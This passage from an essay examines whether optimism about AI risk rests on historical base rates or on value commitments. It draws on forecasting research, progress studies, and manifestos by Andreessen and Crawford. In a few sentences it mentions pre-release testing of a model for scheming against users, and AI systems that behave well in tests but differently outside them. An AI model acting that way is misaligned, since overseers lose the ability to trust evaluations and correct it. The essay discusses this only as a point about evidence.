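# Technological optimism in judgments of AI risk: historical evidence or value commitment?

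## What do technological optimism and base rates mean?

Technological optimism is the view that technology makes the world better on balance, or that people can make it do so. Many who hold this view expect artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well too, and one of their reasons is historical. In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. People feared many of the new technologies of the past.
2. Most of those technologies turned out well.
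3. AI is a new technology.
4. So AI will probably turn out well.

This is ordinary induction, like a commuter expecting the 8:15 to be late because it usually is. The conclusion is only a probability, so one bad technology does not refute it, but the argument can still go wrong in several places.

The share of past technologies that turned out well depends on which ones are counted. A list drawn up from memory will lean towards technologies that people still use, and people tend to give up the ones that hurt them. The share also depends on what "well" means. The car gave people mobility and still kills many of them every year, so a verdict on it requires weighing the two. Even if most technologies turned out well, that is compatible with an occasional disaster, and what people fear from AI is a rare and extreme outcome. The argument also assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever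 respect made them turn out well, which is a much larger claim than the undisputed one that AI is a technology.

### The vocabulary of base rates

A road scheme can illustrate the terms forecasters use for the parts of such an argument. Suppose a county council plans a bypass and its engineers estimate the cost at £100 million. The council could check their drawings. It could also look at how far earlier road schemes went over budget. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives figures from British transport planning in which 40% of road projects overran by at most 10%, and 80% overran by at most 32%.

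Those earlier schemes are the *reference class*, the set of past cases the forecaster uses to estimate the odds. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in that set; here, 60% of schemes overran by more than 10%. A forecast based on this record alone takes the *outside view*, while one built up from the drawings, the schedule and the contractor's promises takes the *inside view*. The council can use the 60% as its *prior*, the probability it gives to a claim before it counts any evidence specific to the case. If test drilling turns up soft ground along the route, the council should raise its estimate from 60% rather than start afresh.

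The record can also be used to set a budget. A council that accepts a 50% chance of overspending needs to set aside £115 million, 15% more than its £100 million estimate, while one that accepts only a 20% chance needs £132 million. The UK's Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted this procedure for large transport projects in 2004.

The historical argument about AI has the same structure. Past technologies are the reference class, the share that turned out well is the base rate, and the optimist's judgment that AI will probably turn out well is a prior.

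### Why forecasters start from the record

The case for the outside view comes from observing how people plan. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team that set out in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year's work, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years. He also rated the team slightly below average. He had not used this knowledge in his own guess a few minutes earlier, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke, and rests his case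 for the method on more general grounds.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they anchor on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past. They also claimed that the outside view, which relies on those statistics, is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than the inside view, which relies on plans and scenarios, when people apply both with equal skill. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites that claim as a reason to begin with reference classes even for AI more capable than humans.

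In the textbook case, as with the bypass, the record made the forecast more pessimistic. The argument about AI uses the record of past technologies for the opposite purpose, to reassure someone who believes a detailed scenario of disaster. The method allows this, because a step-by-step story of how AI escapes human control is an inside view, as is a step-by-step story of how engineers keep it safe. But Kahneman's example concerns people forecasting the success of their own project. Someone who warns of a danger has different hopes and incentives, so their forecast may not err in the same direction or by as much.

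Broader evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of people assign probabilities to questions and are later scored on their accuracy. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile within about three months. One forecaster reasoned about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to detect the second kind of reasoning, the use of comparison classes, in forecasters' written explanations for *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. Among 485 online workers, use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In an earlier set of tournaments, covering 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, the correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature measured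 in the explanations.

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, which is useful but far from decisive. It might also arise because good forecasters do many things well. The same tournaments included an experiment in which organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training that covered reference classes, and the training was associated with a gain of 0.09 standard deviations in accuracy. But the lessons also covered other habits, such as averaging several predictions, so not all of that gain can be attributed to base rates. Karvetski and colleagues say that the outside view will not always give the better forecast, because a crude reference class can group cases that do not belong together.

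Of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament, 279 concerned politics and international relations and only 15 concerned technology. Questions stayed open for 97 days on average, and they were very different from questions about the effects of AI over decades. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, Good Judgment's summary of a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, advises forecasters to look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique, since uniqueness is a matter of degree. But it also advises them not to waste effort on "cloud-like" questions, where even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance. Whether the long-run outcome of AI is such a question is disputed.

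### One case, many classes

Suppose the council drops the bypass and plans a guided busway, a concrete track on which buses run between kerbs. It could be classed as a road or a railway. For the same even chance of overspending, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives an uplift of 15% for roads and 40% for rail. For a £100 million busway, the council could therefore correctly calculate a budget of £115 million from past road projects or £140 million from past rail projects.

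Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies do not show which class to use. The usual advice, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* repeats, is to choose a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. These requirements conflict most when a project depends on a new technology, because the narrow class is then nearly empty. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot settle it for an individual case. The arrival of advanced AI is an individual case, so those tools would not settle which class to use for it.

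Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants are in a similar position, since no commercial plant exists. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), leading institutions now adjust their estimates using cost overruns on other very large projects. The paper acknowledges that overrun patterns may not carry over from one field to another, but argues that using them is the only pragmatic way to base the adjustments on data. An optimist could make much the same argument for judging AI by past technologies, which would be a fair reason to start from that record but a weak reason to be confident in the result.

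Candidate reference classes for AI include earlier inventions, defective products and the arrival of a more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff obtains priors for human extinction that differ more than a thousandfold depending on how one chooses and combines these classes. A common complaint is that this leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That seems right, and it applies to both sides. Someone who compares AI to electricity needs to argue for that choice of class, as does someone who compares it to humans arriving among the mammoths.

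Estimating a base rate requires choosing which members of the class to count, as well as what belongs in the class. Planners who think of comparable projects tend to recall successful ones, so the method requires them to collect the failures too. Even careful collection can miss some failures. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) uses a large set of project data but includes only projects with high-quality written records, and warns that projects in general may perform worse than those in the sample.

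### From usual outcomes to extreme ones

Base rates are best at predicting usual outcomes. The figures for roads show where half of the schemes end up and where four-fifths do, but not how bad the remaining fifth can get. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* reports that cost overruns have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held when the researchers separated projects by size, duration and date. In data like these, a typical result is a poor guide to the worst one, and a few cases can account for much of the total loss. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that the outside view, because it works from precedent, may fail to predict outcomes that lie beyond every precedent, but adds that it will still be the more accurate view for most projects.

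That exception matters little to a road builder, but it is the subject of the debate about AI. The debate concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and people in it use "p(doom)" for the probability that advanced AI causes one. Nobody has a record of human extinctions to consult. So "most technologies turned out well" can be true, and can support a forecast that AI will bring ordinary benefits, while barely changing p(doom). To get from that record to a low p(doom), the optimist needs an extra premise, for instance that people notice dangerous technologies in time to correct them.

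The term also covers quite different outcomes. In Collier and Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier complains of conversations in which one person means extinction while the other means a future where AI confines humans to Earth as a lush nature preserve. Two people who define doom differently can give different figures for p(doom) even if they agree about what will happen.

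### Progress studies

Much of the historical case for optimism now comes from a movement called progress studies. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, named it in a July 2019 article for *The Atlantic*. The excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) defines progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Collison and Cowen wanted a field that would study how this advancement happened and help speed it up. Coyle (2019) reports that many academics took offence and pointed to the large body of existing research. Others took up the name, and Collison lists a new magazine, *Works in Progress*, among the responses.

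From the start, Collison and Cowen compared the field to medicine rather than biology. Doctors study disease because they believe health is good, and people in the movement study growth and invention because they believe people should have more of both. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress* identifies this openly normative approach as the real novelty of the proposal.

Jason Crawford, a writer in the movement and Collier's partner in the exchange, gives three motives for joining: the historical record, a wish to defend Enlightenment values such as reason and liberty, and worry that progress has slowed over the last fifty years or so. Crawford holds that AI, "like any new technology", creates risk, which people should identify and reduce, for example by testing models before release. But Crawford does not infer a low p(doom) from this, and reports that people in the movement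 tend to refuse to give such numbers when there are too many unknowns. Anyone who thinks there are too many unknowns for a high estimate, however, cannot use the historical record to support a low one. Collier rejects the refusal altogether, because most arguments about AI risk, in Collier's view, start from specific observations of existing technologies.

### Expectations and commitments

A factual expectation is a claim about what will happen, such as "The bypass will cost more than £110 million", and events can prove it wrong. A value commitment is a judgment about what is good or worth pursuing, such as "The county ought to put quiet villages ahead of fast traffic". Observations alone cannot refute such a judgment, though a traffic count might change how the county should act on it.

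A single sentence can combine a historical claim with a value judgment. Crawford calls the progress of the last few centuries "the greatest thing ever to happen to humanity". Figures on incomes and infant deaths can help test the historical claim, but the ranking also depends on what one counts as great and whose losses one subtracts. Collier, arguing from the side of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, lists nearly the same sentence among "facts" and agrees with it. The value judgment goes unnoticed because Crawford and Collier share it.

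"AI will turn out well" is a sentence of this sort, whether the speaker means it as a prediction or as a resolve to bring the good outcome about. In Collier's nature preserve, everyone might be healthy, safe and rich while machines make every large decision. Two people could both expect this future, but one would call it a success and the other an existential catastrophe. The same difficulty affects the historical record. A cost overrun can be measured in pounds without a theory of the good life, but a base rate for technologies that "turned out well" depends on somebody's values before any forecasting starts.

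One way to separate the forecast from the value judgment in such a claim is to ask what would make the speaker withdraw it. If a run of serious accidents would, the speaker was at least partly forecasting, but if nothing would, the claim didn't depend on the history cited for it. Critics of AI should answer the same question. "AI is too dangerous to build" combines an estimate of the danger with a judgment about how much danger the benefits are worth, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may agree with the claim while someone who puts the chance at 10% rejects it.

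## What kinds of claim do technological optimists make?

In September 2019 a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, what people could do about climate change. He replied that with enough ingenuity and determination "you can invent your way out of any box", that humans needed to do so now, and that "I'm sure we're going to do it". Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), calls this a classic example of technological optimism. The reply contains a claim about what invention can achieve, a call to action and a forecast. Evidence bears on each differently.

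Most of what technological optimists assert falls into four kinds:

- a generalisation about the past, such as "most technologies left people better off"
- an explanation of why people manage to solve their problems
- a resolve to work for a good outcome
- an evaluation, such as "economic growth is good"

Only generalisations and explanations are evidence for the forecast that AI will turn out well. An evaluation can be a reason to want a technology, but it does not make the technology more likely to work. A resolve to make AI turn out well can make that outcome more likely only by changing what people do.

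### Generalisations about the past

Danaher's main example of a generalisation is Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which argues that life has improved over the past 250 to 300 years on many measures, including life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and infectious disease. Statistics could contradict any of these claims, and people who think Pinker overlooked something can collect the missing data. Danaher therefore sees nothing irrational in optimism about the present.

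The claim that technology caused the improvement needs separate evidence. Pinker treats new farming and medical techniques as the immediate cause and credits the ideas of the Enlightenment with making them possible. If changes in law or government were the main cause, the trends would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence of what to expect from a new technology.

Jason Crawford, whose exchange with Clara Collier came up earlier, makes a bolder generalisation in a June 2025 chapter on Crawford's newsletter, The Roots of Progress. Crawford writes that over the long run, "blind" optimism would have predicted events better than "sober" pessimism, because people did find the next oil field, the next type of engine and the next antibiotic. This is a claim about forecasting accuracy, so one could test it by collecting dated predictions of both sorts and scoring them. Crawford instead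 lists solutions people found, which doesn't show how often they looked for one and failed. The pessimists in question were also predicting stagnation, so even a poor record would not tell us much about warnings that a new technology will do irreversible harm.

### Explanations of why people solve problems

Unlike a trend alone, an explanation gives a reason to expect the trend to continue and some idea of what would stop it. The economist Julian Simon offered one in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). As Danaher summarises it, growth depends on ideas rather than on any particular material, and ideas are in principle unlimited, so an economy can switch materials when it needs to. If copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds a new deposit, designs a product that uses less copper or replaces copper cable with glass fibre.

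Drinks cans illustrate both the explanation and the dispute about it. Aluminium cans weighed 85 grams when they were introduced in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics whom Danaher cites reply that the weight of one can is the wrong measure, because people make far more cans and total use of most resources has kept rising. Strong evidence against Simon would be a vital material that became steadily more expensive for decades while nobody could replace it, despite strong incentives to do so.

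Simon's mechanism also depends on advance warning. Copper gets expensive long before it runs out, which gives people time to respond. A technology that fails suddenly might give no such signal. So even someone who fully accepts Simon's argument about resources needs a further argument to apply it to AI accidents.

The physicist David Deutsch offers a more general explanation, which is that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. With the right knowledge, people could solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve. A passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced online as *The Principle of Optimism*, illustrates this with a prisoner who hopes to escape. If the escape will depend on a new idea, the prisoner cannot know that idea today, so should not plan as if it will never exist. Deutsch adds that, as mathematicians know, a hard problem is not necessarily one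 that people are unlikely to solve.

That last point is correct, and it counts against moving directly from "controlling advanced AI is difficult" to "we will probably fail". But the prisoner also cannot plan on the assumption that the idea *will* exist. Deutsch's principle has no deadline, so even if the prisoner dies the night before the idea would have come, the problem was still soluble. A proof that physics makes some evil unavoidable would count against the principle, but almost nothing in history could. For the same reason, the principle is of little help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe this century.

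Crawford's explanation, in the same June 2025 chapter, begins with the number of untried possibilities. By one estimate, more than 10⁶⁰ small molecules are possible, while the large chemical databases list about 10⁸. Crawford calculates that a blind search would take 10³² researchers, each testing a molecule every nanosecond, over a hundred billion years. Intelligence makes the search feasible because good solutions often lie near other good solutions and because people can work out where to look. For example, winemakers relied on slow and unreliable bacteria to soften the acid in wine until biologists moved the relevant bacterial gene into yeast.

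The argument makes it plausible that a great many useful things remain to be found. It does not show that they include the solution to a given problem, or that people will find it in time, and a space that large presumably contains harmful things too. Crawford recommends treating any argument that progress cannot continue as a claim that "a certain problem can't be solved". This is helpful for thinking about resource shortages, but it misstates the usual worry about AI. Someone who fears a catastrophe can agree that the problem of controlling AI can be solved and still expect companies to build a dangerous system before anyone solves it.

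### Resolves and evaluations

Crawford separates forecasts from resolutions to act more clearly than most writers on either side. *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, an essay on the Roots of Progress blog, defines descriptive optimism as the expectation that good things will happen. This expectation varies by case, and Crawford was mildly optimistic about efforts against the coronavirus but fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work for good outcomes, however good or bad the prospects. A person can have prescriptive optimism without descriptive optimism, as in the motto Crawford borrows from Romain Rolland and Antonio Gramsci, "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will".

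Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had expressed a similar resolve as a duty. He held that the future is open and that everyone's actions help to shape it, so people ought to fight for a better world instead of prophesying evil. No observation can refute a duty, but this one has a factual premise, because there would be nothing to fight for if events were already fixed. The duty also doesn't specify how to fight for a better world, so a researcher who trains a larger model to cure diseases and a campaigner who wants to stop that model could both claim to be following Popper.

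Statements of resolve often sound like forecasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once tweeted that "Techno-optimism is the only good solution to our current problems" (quoted in Thierer, *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*). An attitude can solve a problem only by changing how people behave, so the tweet is best read as a recommendation.

Evaluations differ in how much they depend on facts. In the summary of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford calls science, technology and industry good "not in themselves" but because they promote human well-being. Evidence that a technology made people's lives worse would therefore give Crawford a reason to stop calling it good. Someone who values discovery for its own sake could accept the same evidence without changing their evaluation.

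### Danaher's modest defence

Danaher tries to work out which combinations of these claims a reasonable person could hold. Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good prevails over bad, or will prevail, and that technology is a large part of the reason. A stance here is a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time, something like a policy. Every techno-optimist therefore has both expectations and commitments under this definition, and it is useful to ask how much of each a person has.

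Technological optimism varies in strength. Strong optimists believe that good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is necessary and sufficient for this. Moderate optimists believe that good will probably prevail by a fair margin, with technology playing an important part. Weak optimists believe only that good might prevail by a small margin, and that technology would help without being decisive. People can also mix these positions, for instance by claiming only that an enormous improvement is possible.

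Whatever its strength, a defence needs four premises. Using Pinker's material, they might go like this:

1. Facts: people live much longer than they did in 1800.
2. Values: long and healthy lives are good.
3. Evaluation: judged by that value and others like it, the good now outweighs the bad.
4. Technology: medicine and farming methods played a key role in bringing this about.

Critics can attack any of these claims. Some dispute the choice of values, and others argue that people's standards rise as fast as their circumstances improve. Danaher thinks optimists have decent answers to both objections, but he gives up the strong form of optimism because of two others.

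One objection to technological optimism is that nobody can reliably predict technology more than a few years ahead. Danaher calls this objection "unassailable" in a sense, and it rules out certainty that the good will prevail. Another objection is that technology is not enough to make the good prevail. People can use inventions for harm, as with the nuclear bomb, so a good outcome also depends on how a society selects among its ideas. Markets favour profitable ideas, democracies favour popular ones and science favours ones that other researchers can replicate. Danaher points out that none of these institutions selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail.

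Danaher is left with an agency-based optimism, adapted from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. On this view, it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail, and whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to do what success requires, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it. The support comes from psychological studies of couples, and of patients with HIV or breast cancer, in which people with positive beliefs about their power to affect the outcome tended to do better.

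These studies are a weak basis for conclusions about AI. A patient's confidence affects the patient's own habits and stress, and it may partly reflect a milder illness. Confidence about AI is spread across companies, governments and the public, and a confident company might skip a precaution. Danaher anticipates part of this by insisting that optimists must act rather than relax. Still, someone who puts p(doom) at 90% could accept every step of the argument, because a 10% chance of success is still worth working for. The argument is therefore a reasonable defence of working for a good outcome, but it doesn't support a low p(doom).

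### Does optimism require that good prevails?

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts much of this analysis but rejects the definition. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if they have no opinion on whether good outweighs bad overall. The definition works even less well for single technologies, since someone can be optimistic about gene editing without thinking it will make good outweigh bad in the world. Königs adds that we ask about optimism mainly to decide whether to speed up, regulate or stop technology, and for that we need to know whether technology improves things.

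Danaher had already considered and rejected an improvement-based definition. If the world is dreadful and everyone will soon get one extra ice cream a week, things will improve, but it would be odd to call that optimism. Requiring a "substantial" improvement would exclude this case, but the threshold would be arbitrary. This is a sensible worry about optimism as a general outlook, but Königs's approach works better for decisions about AI, because a new technology can be worth having in a bad world and not worth having in a good one.

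Königs also refines the improvement view to account for risk. On the refined version, an optimist thinks the whole range of possible outcomes, weighted by probability, is good enough that we should prefer the technology to the status quo. Someone who believes a technology has an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing human extinction is, for Königs, a pessimist about it, even though the most likely result is good. This points to a weakness in the historical argument for optimism about AI, because "it will probably turn out well" might be true and still not be optimism in the sense that matters for the decision. How small the chance of extinction would have to be for someone to count as an optimist is partly a value judgment, so even the definition involves values.

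### Six claims from a manifesto

The best-known recent statement of technological optimism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). It makes well over a hundred short assertions, many of which begin "We believe". The table sorts six of them.

| Claim | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines" | Generalisation, as one of a list of successes | Problems that people failed to solve, or that inventions caused |
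| We "will always be the masters of technology" | Generalisation, extended to the future | Systems that their operators cannot control |
| There is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve | Explanation, close to Deutsch's | Almost nothing, as it has no deadline |
| "We have a duty to be optimistic" | Resolve | Proof that effort makes no difference |
| Advancing technology is "one of the most virtuous things that we can do" | Evaluation | No observation alone |
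| "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" | Forecast, used to support an evaluation | A slowdown that cost no lives |

Andreessen's most important claim for AI is that people are, have been and always will be the masters of technology. He states this in one sentence and doesn't argue that what was true in the past will stay true. Critics of AI dispute that inference.

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths is probably true, because if AI speeds up medicine, some patients will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. But he also calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder", which leaves out any lives a delay might save. Someone who thought rapid development had a 10% chance of killing everyone could agree that delay would lead to some deaths and still favour delay.

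In his manifesto, Andreessen quotes the idea that we have a duty to be optimistic and attributes it to Deutsch, who credits Popper. The quotation comes after a long series of factual claims, so a reader could easily take it for their conclusion.

Ashcroft, in *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, treats the "no material problem" line as an ideology. That seems fair for that line, but less fair for the one about vaccines, which is a true statement about the past. Andreessen does not treat the other side's claims as claims of fact. He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what his manifesto calls a "demoralization campaign", and he attributes such fears to resentment. He has argued elsewhere that fear of AI is a moral panic. Yet in the manifesto he also endorses "testing ideas empirically", which is a good standard for judging the manifesto itself.

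### A more conditional manifesto

Crawford's *Techno-Humanist Manifesto* makes some of the same generalisations as Andreessen's, but with more conditions. Crawford released it online in chapters, finishing on 15 October 2025, and announced that December that MIT Press would publish a revised version. A bookseller now lists the book as *The Progress Manifesto*, due on 4 May 2027.

In the chapter *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford includes "rogue AI" among the costs and risks of progress. Crawford also rejects the belief that every problem has a technological solution, so the two manifestos directly disagree. Road deaths, for example, fell because of driving lessons, licences and campaigns against drunk driving as well as seat belts and air bags.

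The chapter's history of electrical safety shows what the conditions are. Electricity at first increased the number of fires, and in the early 1890s insurers traced the cause to faulty products and wiring. They then sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested toasters, wires and building columns, sometimes by setting them alight. By 1923 it had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. The effort succeeded because people noticed the harm, found the cause and had the money and authority to change what manufacturers sold.

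Crawford concedes that in the past people were often burned, poisoned or choked before anyone fixed the problem, but argues that developers now look for dangers earlier. The AI example is OpenAI's o1 model, which testers checked before release for cyberattack skills and for signs of scheming against its users. Evidence can change this expectation, and Crawford would have less reason for it if laboratories cut back their testing or the tests kept missing serious faults. The comparison with electrical testing may be too generous to AI testing. An engineer who burns a column in a furnace learns how columns fail in fires, whereas an AI model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it.

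### Do the critics' manifestos differ?

Danaher notes that the four-premise template works equally well for pessimists, and the four kinds of claim apply to them too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with two texts by critics of AI. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI smarter than humans would probably wipe them out. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text for its vision of the future, its social values, its view of science and the amount of control it leaves to humans.

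MIRI appeals to survival, Andreessen to growth and DAIR to justice. Despite these differences, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred remedy, which is a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community control for DAIR.

The study gives a useful account of three texts, but it is weak evidence about the movements behind them, because it uses a single document for each and relies on interpretation, with no count that another reader could check. Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to examine *how* the groups present AI's future as inevitable, so they were likely to find that the groups do this. The claim that "disaster will follow unless we act" is a conditional forecast, not really determinism. A doctor makes the same kind of forecast when telling a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics,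 and the right response is to ask for the evidence. MIRI should give its readers evidence that superhuman AI would be so dangerous, and Andreessen should give them evidence that it would stay under control.

### Telling evidence from commitment

Three tests help to show how far a person's expectation depends on evidence. They work on pessimists as well as optimists.

**Can the person name an observation that would lower the expectation?** This is the earlier question about what would make a speaker withdraw a claim, except that the observation must be possible before the outcome is settled. An optimist who would change their mind only if AI killed everyone has not named one. Crawford's descriptive optimism meets this test because it varies with the facts of each case. Andreessen's manifesto includes no such observation for AI. A critic who expects catastrophe should also be able to name one,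 such as many years in which increasingly capable systems stayed under control. If the critic answers that a deceptive system would behave well too, good behaviour is at most weak evidence for that person, who needs to name something else.

**Does the expectation change when the cases change?** Suppose an optimist lists 20 technologies, of which 18 turned out well, and concludes that AI has a 90% chance of doing the same. Someone then points out ten failures missing from the list, which lowers the rate to 18 out of 30, or 60%. The optimist can lower the estimate or explain why those ten do not belong. If the estimate stays at 90% with no explanation, it was not based on the list. It might rest on a theory like Simon's instead, which is legitimate, but then the optimist needs to defend the theory.

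Optimists who argue from technology's general record may not apply the same reasoning to nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Both came from new knowledge, so "most technologies turned out well" applies to them as much as to AI, but few people find it reassuring in those cases. Andreessen comes closer than most, quoting with approval a 1953 remark by an American atomic energy commissioner that nuclear weapons had been the nation's main shield. Danaher doubts that even the case from deterrence could make the bomb good all things considered. An optimist who treats these technologies as exceptions must have some rule for identifying exceptions, such as whether a single failure could kill millions. The argument about AI then depends on whether AI falls under that rule, which the general record of technology cannot settle.

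Crawford's own history contains a case of this sort. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms feared creating dangerous pathogens, so they called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments until experts could agree on safety rules. The experts did so in 1975 at a conference at Asilomar in California. Crawford presents this as a model of how researchers should behave. Someone who admires that halt cannot reject a halt to AI development simply because technology usually turns out well, since that was just as true in 1974.

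## How have past technologies turned out?

Most people alive in 1800 were poor, and many died young. The improvement since then is the strongest evidence the optimists have.

| Worldwide measure | Early 1800s | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | about 30 years | about 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before the age of five | more than 4 in 10 | fewer than 1 in 25 (2024) |
| People in extreme poverty | about 8 in 10 | about 1 in 10 (2025) |

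The early figures are rough because historians reconstruct them from the few countries that kept good records. The poverty measures also differ, since the World Bank now draws its line at $3 a day, while estimates for the 1820s use older lines or the cost of a minimal diet and shelter. Still, no plausible correction would reverse changes this large. Average income also rose about tenfold over two centuries, according to *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011).

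Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, report that American income per person is 25 times its level in 1820. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018. In 1900, 18% of American boys died before their first birthday. At 2005 death rates, a group of newborns would not lose 18% of its members until age 62.

The World Health Organization announced in *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. That is less than half the number in 2000, but the rate of improvement has fallen by more than 60% since 2015.

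It is harder to say how much of the long improvement came from technology. Vaccines and antibiotics are clear cases. Clean water came from public works, but Jones and Summers point out that cities built those works because Pasteur and others had shown that germs cause disease. They make the same argument about campaigns against smoking, which relied on research into its harms. But part of that gain came from undoing the damage done by cigarettes, an earlier product.

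### What a dollar of research returns

Jones and Summers try to value all American innovation at once by imagining that the country stops research and development for one year and then picks up where it left off. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7% of GDP, but every later improvement arrives a year late. Income per person normally grows by 1.8% a year, so people are about 1.8% poorer in every future year than they would have been.

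To compare a single saving with a permanent loss, economists discount future money by a fixed percentage a year. At 5%, losing 1.8% of income for ever is equivalent to losing 36% of one year's income today. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore:

(growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of GDP = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 13.3

On this calculation, a dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits. The figure ranges from $66.70 at a 1% discount rate to $6.70 at 10%.

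Jones and Summers then consider why $13.30 might be too high. If research takes 20 years to pay off, the return drops to $4.90. If firms must build new machines and buildings before new ideas are useful, that cost counts too, and the return drops to between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise it, since official statistics miss many improvements in quality and GDP leaves out the value of a longer life. They settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, and think $10 or even $20 is possible.

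The great advantage of this economy-wide calculation is that it includes the cost of every failed project and the waste when several teams work on the same idea. Earlier researchers had studied particular inventions and found a median return to society of 71% a year across 37 industrial innovations, but people rarely write case studies of inventions that came to nothing.

The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that growth would stop without investment in innovation. Some improvements need no such investment, as when workers find a better way to do a familiar job. If half of all growth came about this way, the lowest estimate would fall from $4 to $2, which is still a good return. A more serious problem for the argument about AI is that the calculation does not subtract harms that GDP leaves out. Life expectancy reflects some of these harms, since deaths from lung cancer lower it,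 but it cannot reflect damage that has yet to happen, such as most of the effects of climate change.

### More people, but not richer ones

Two centuries is a short part of the history of technology. People invented ploughs, mills, ships and writing over the thousands of years before 1800, yet the typical person remained about as poor. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus proposed that this happens because better technology feeds more people, who then use up the gain.

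Ashraf and Galor set this out in a simple model in which each child has one parent and each worker spends a fixed share of income on raising children. If that share is a fifth and raising a child takes 100 bushels of grain, a worker who earns 500 bushels raises one child, and the population stays level. If a better plough then raises earnings to 600 bushels, workers have an average of 1.2 children each. The population grows, and more people crowd onto the same land until each worker earns 500 bushels again.

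In the model, long-run income equals the cost of a child divided by the share of income spent on children. Technology does not affect long-run income, but doubling the level of technology doubles population density.

Testing this against history is difficult because inventions might increase the population, but a large population might also produce more inventions. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the date when people in each country's territory began farming, because an early start gave a society a lead in writing, metalwork and transport that lasted into the Middle Ages. As a further check, they used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that each region had in prehistory, which is unlikely to have affected later populations except by influencing when farming began.

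Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a 1.09% denser population in the year 1500. In the check based on wild species, which covered 96 countries, the estimated effect was 2.08%. Only 31 countries had income estimates for that year. In those countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a 1.34% denser population but only a 0.16% higher income, and Ashraf and Galor could not distinguish the income effect from zero.

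The study covered 31 countries and could have missed a small effect on income. Its margin of error allows for an income gain of about 0.4%, and the income figures are rough estimates. In two of six versions of the test that gave more weight to countries with better data or larger populations, a small effect on income began to appear. The study is therefore consistent with some improvement in living standards, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people received most of the benefit. Whether having more people at the same standard of living is itself good is a question about values.

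### The health of the first farmers

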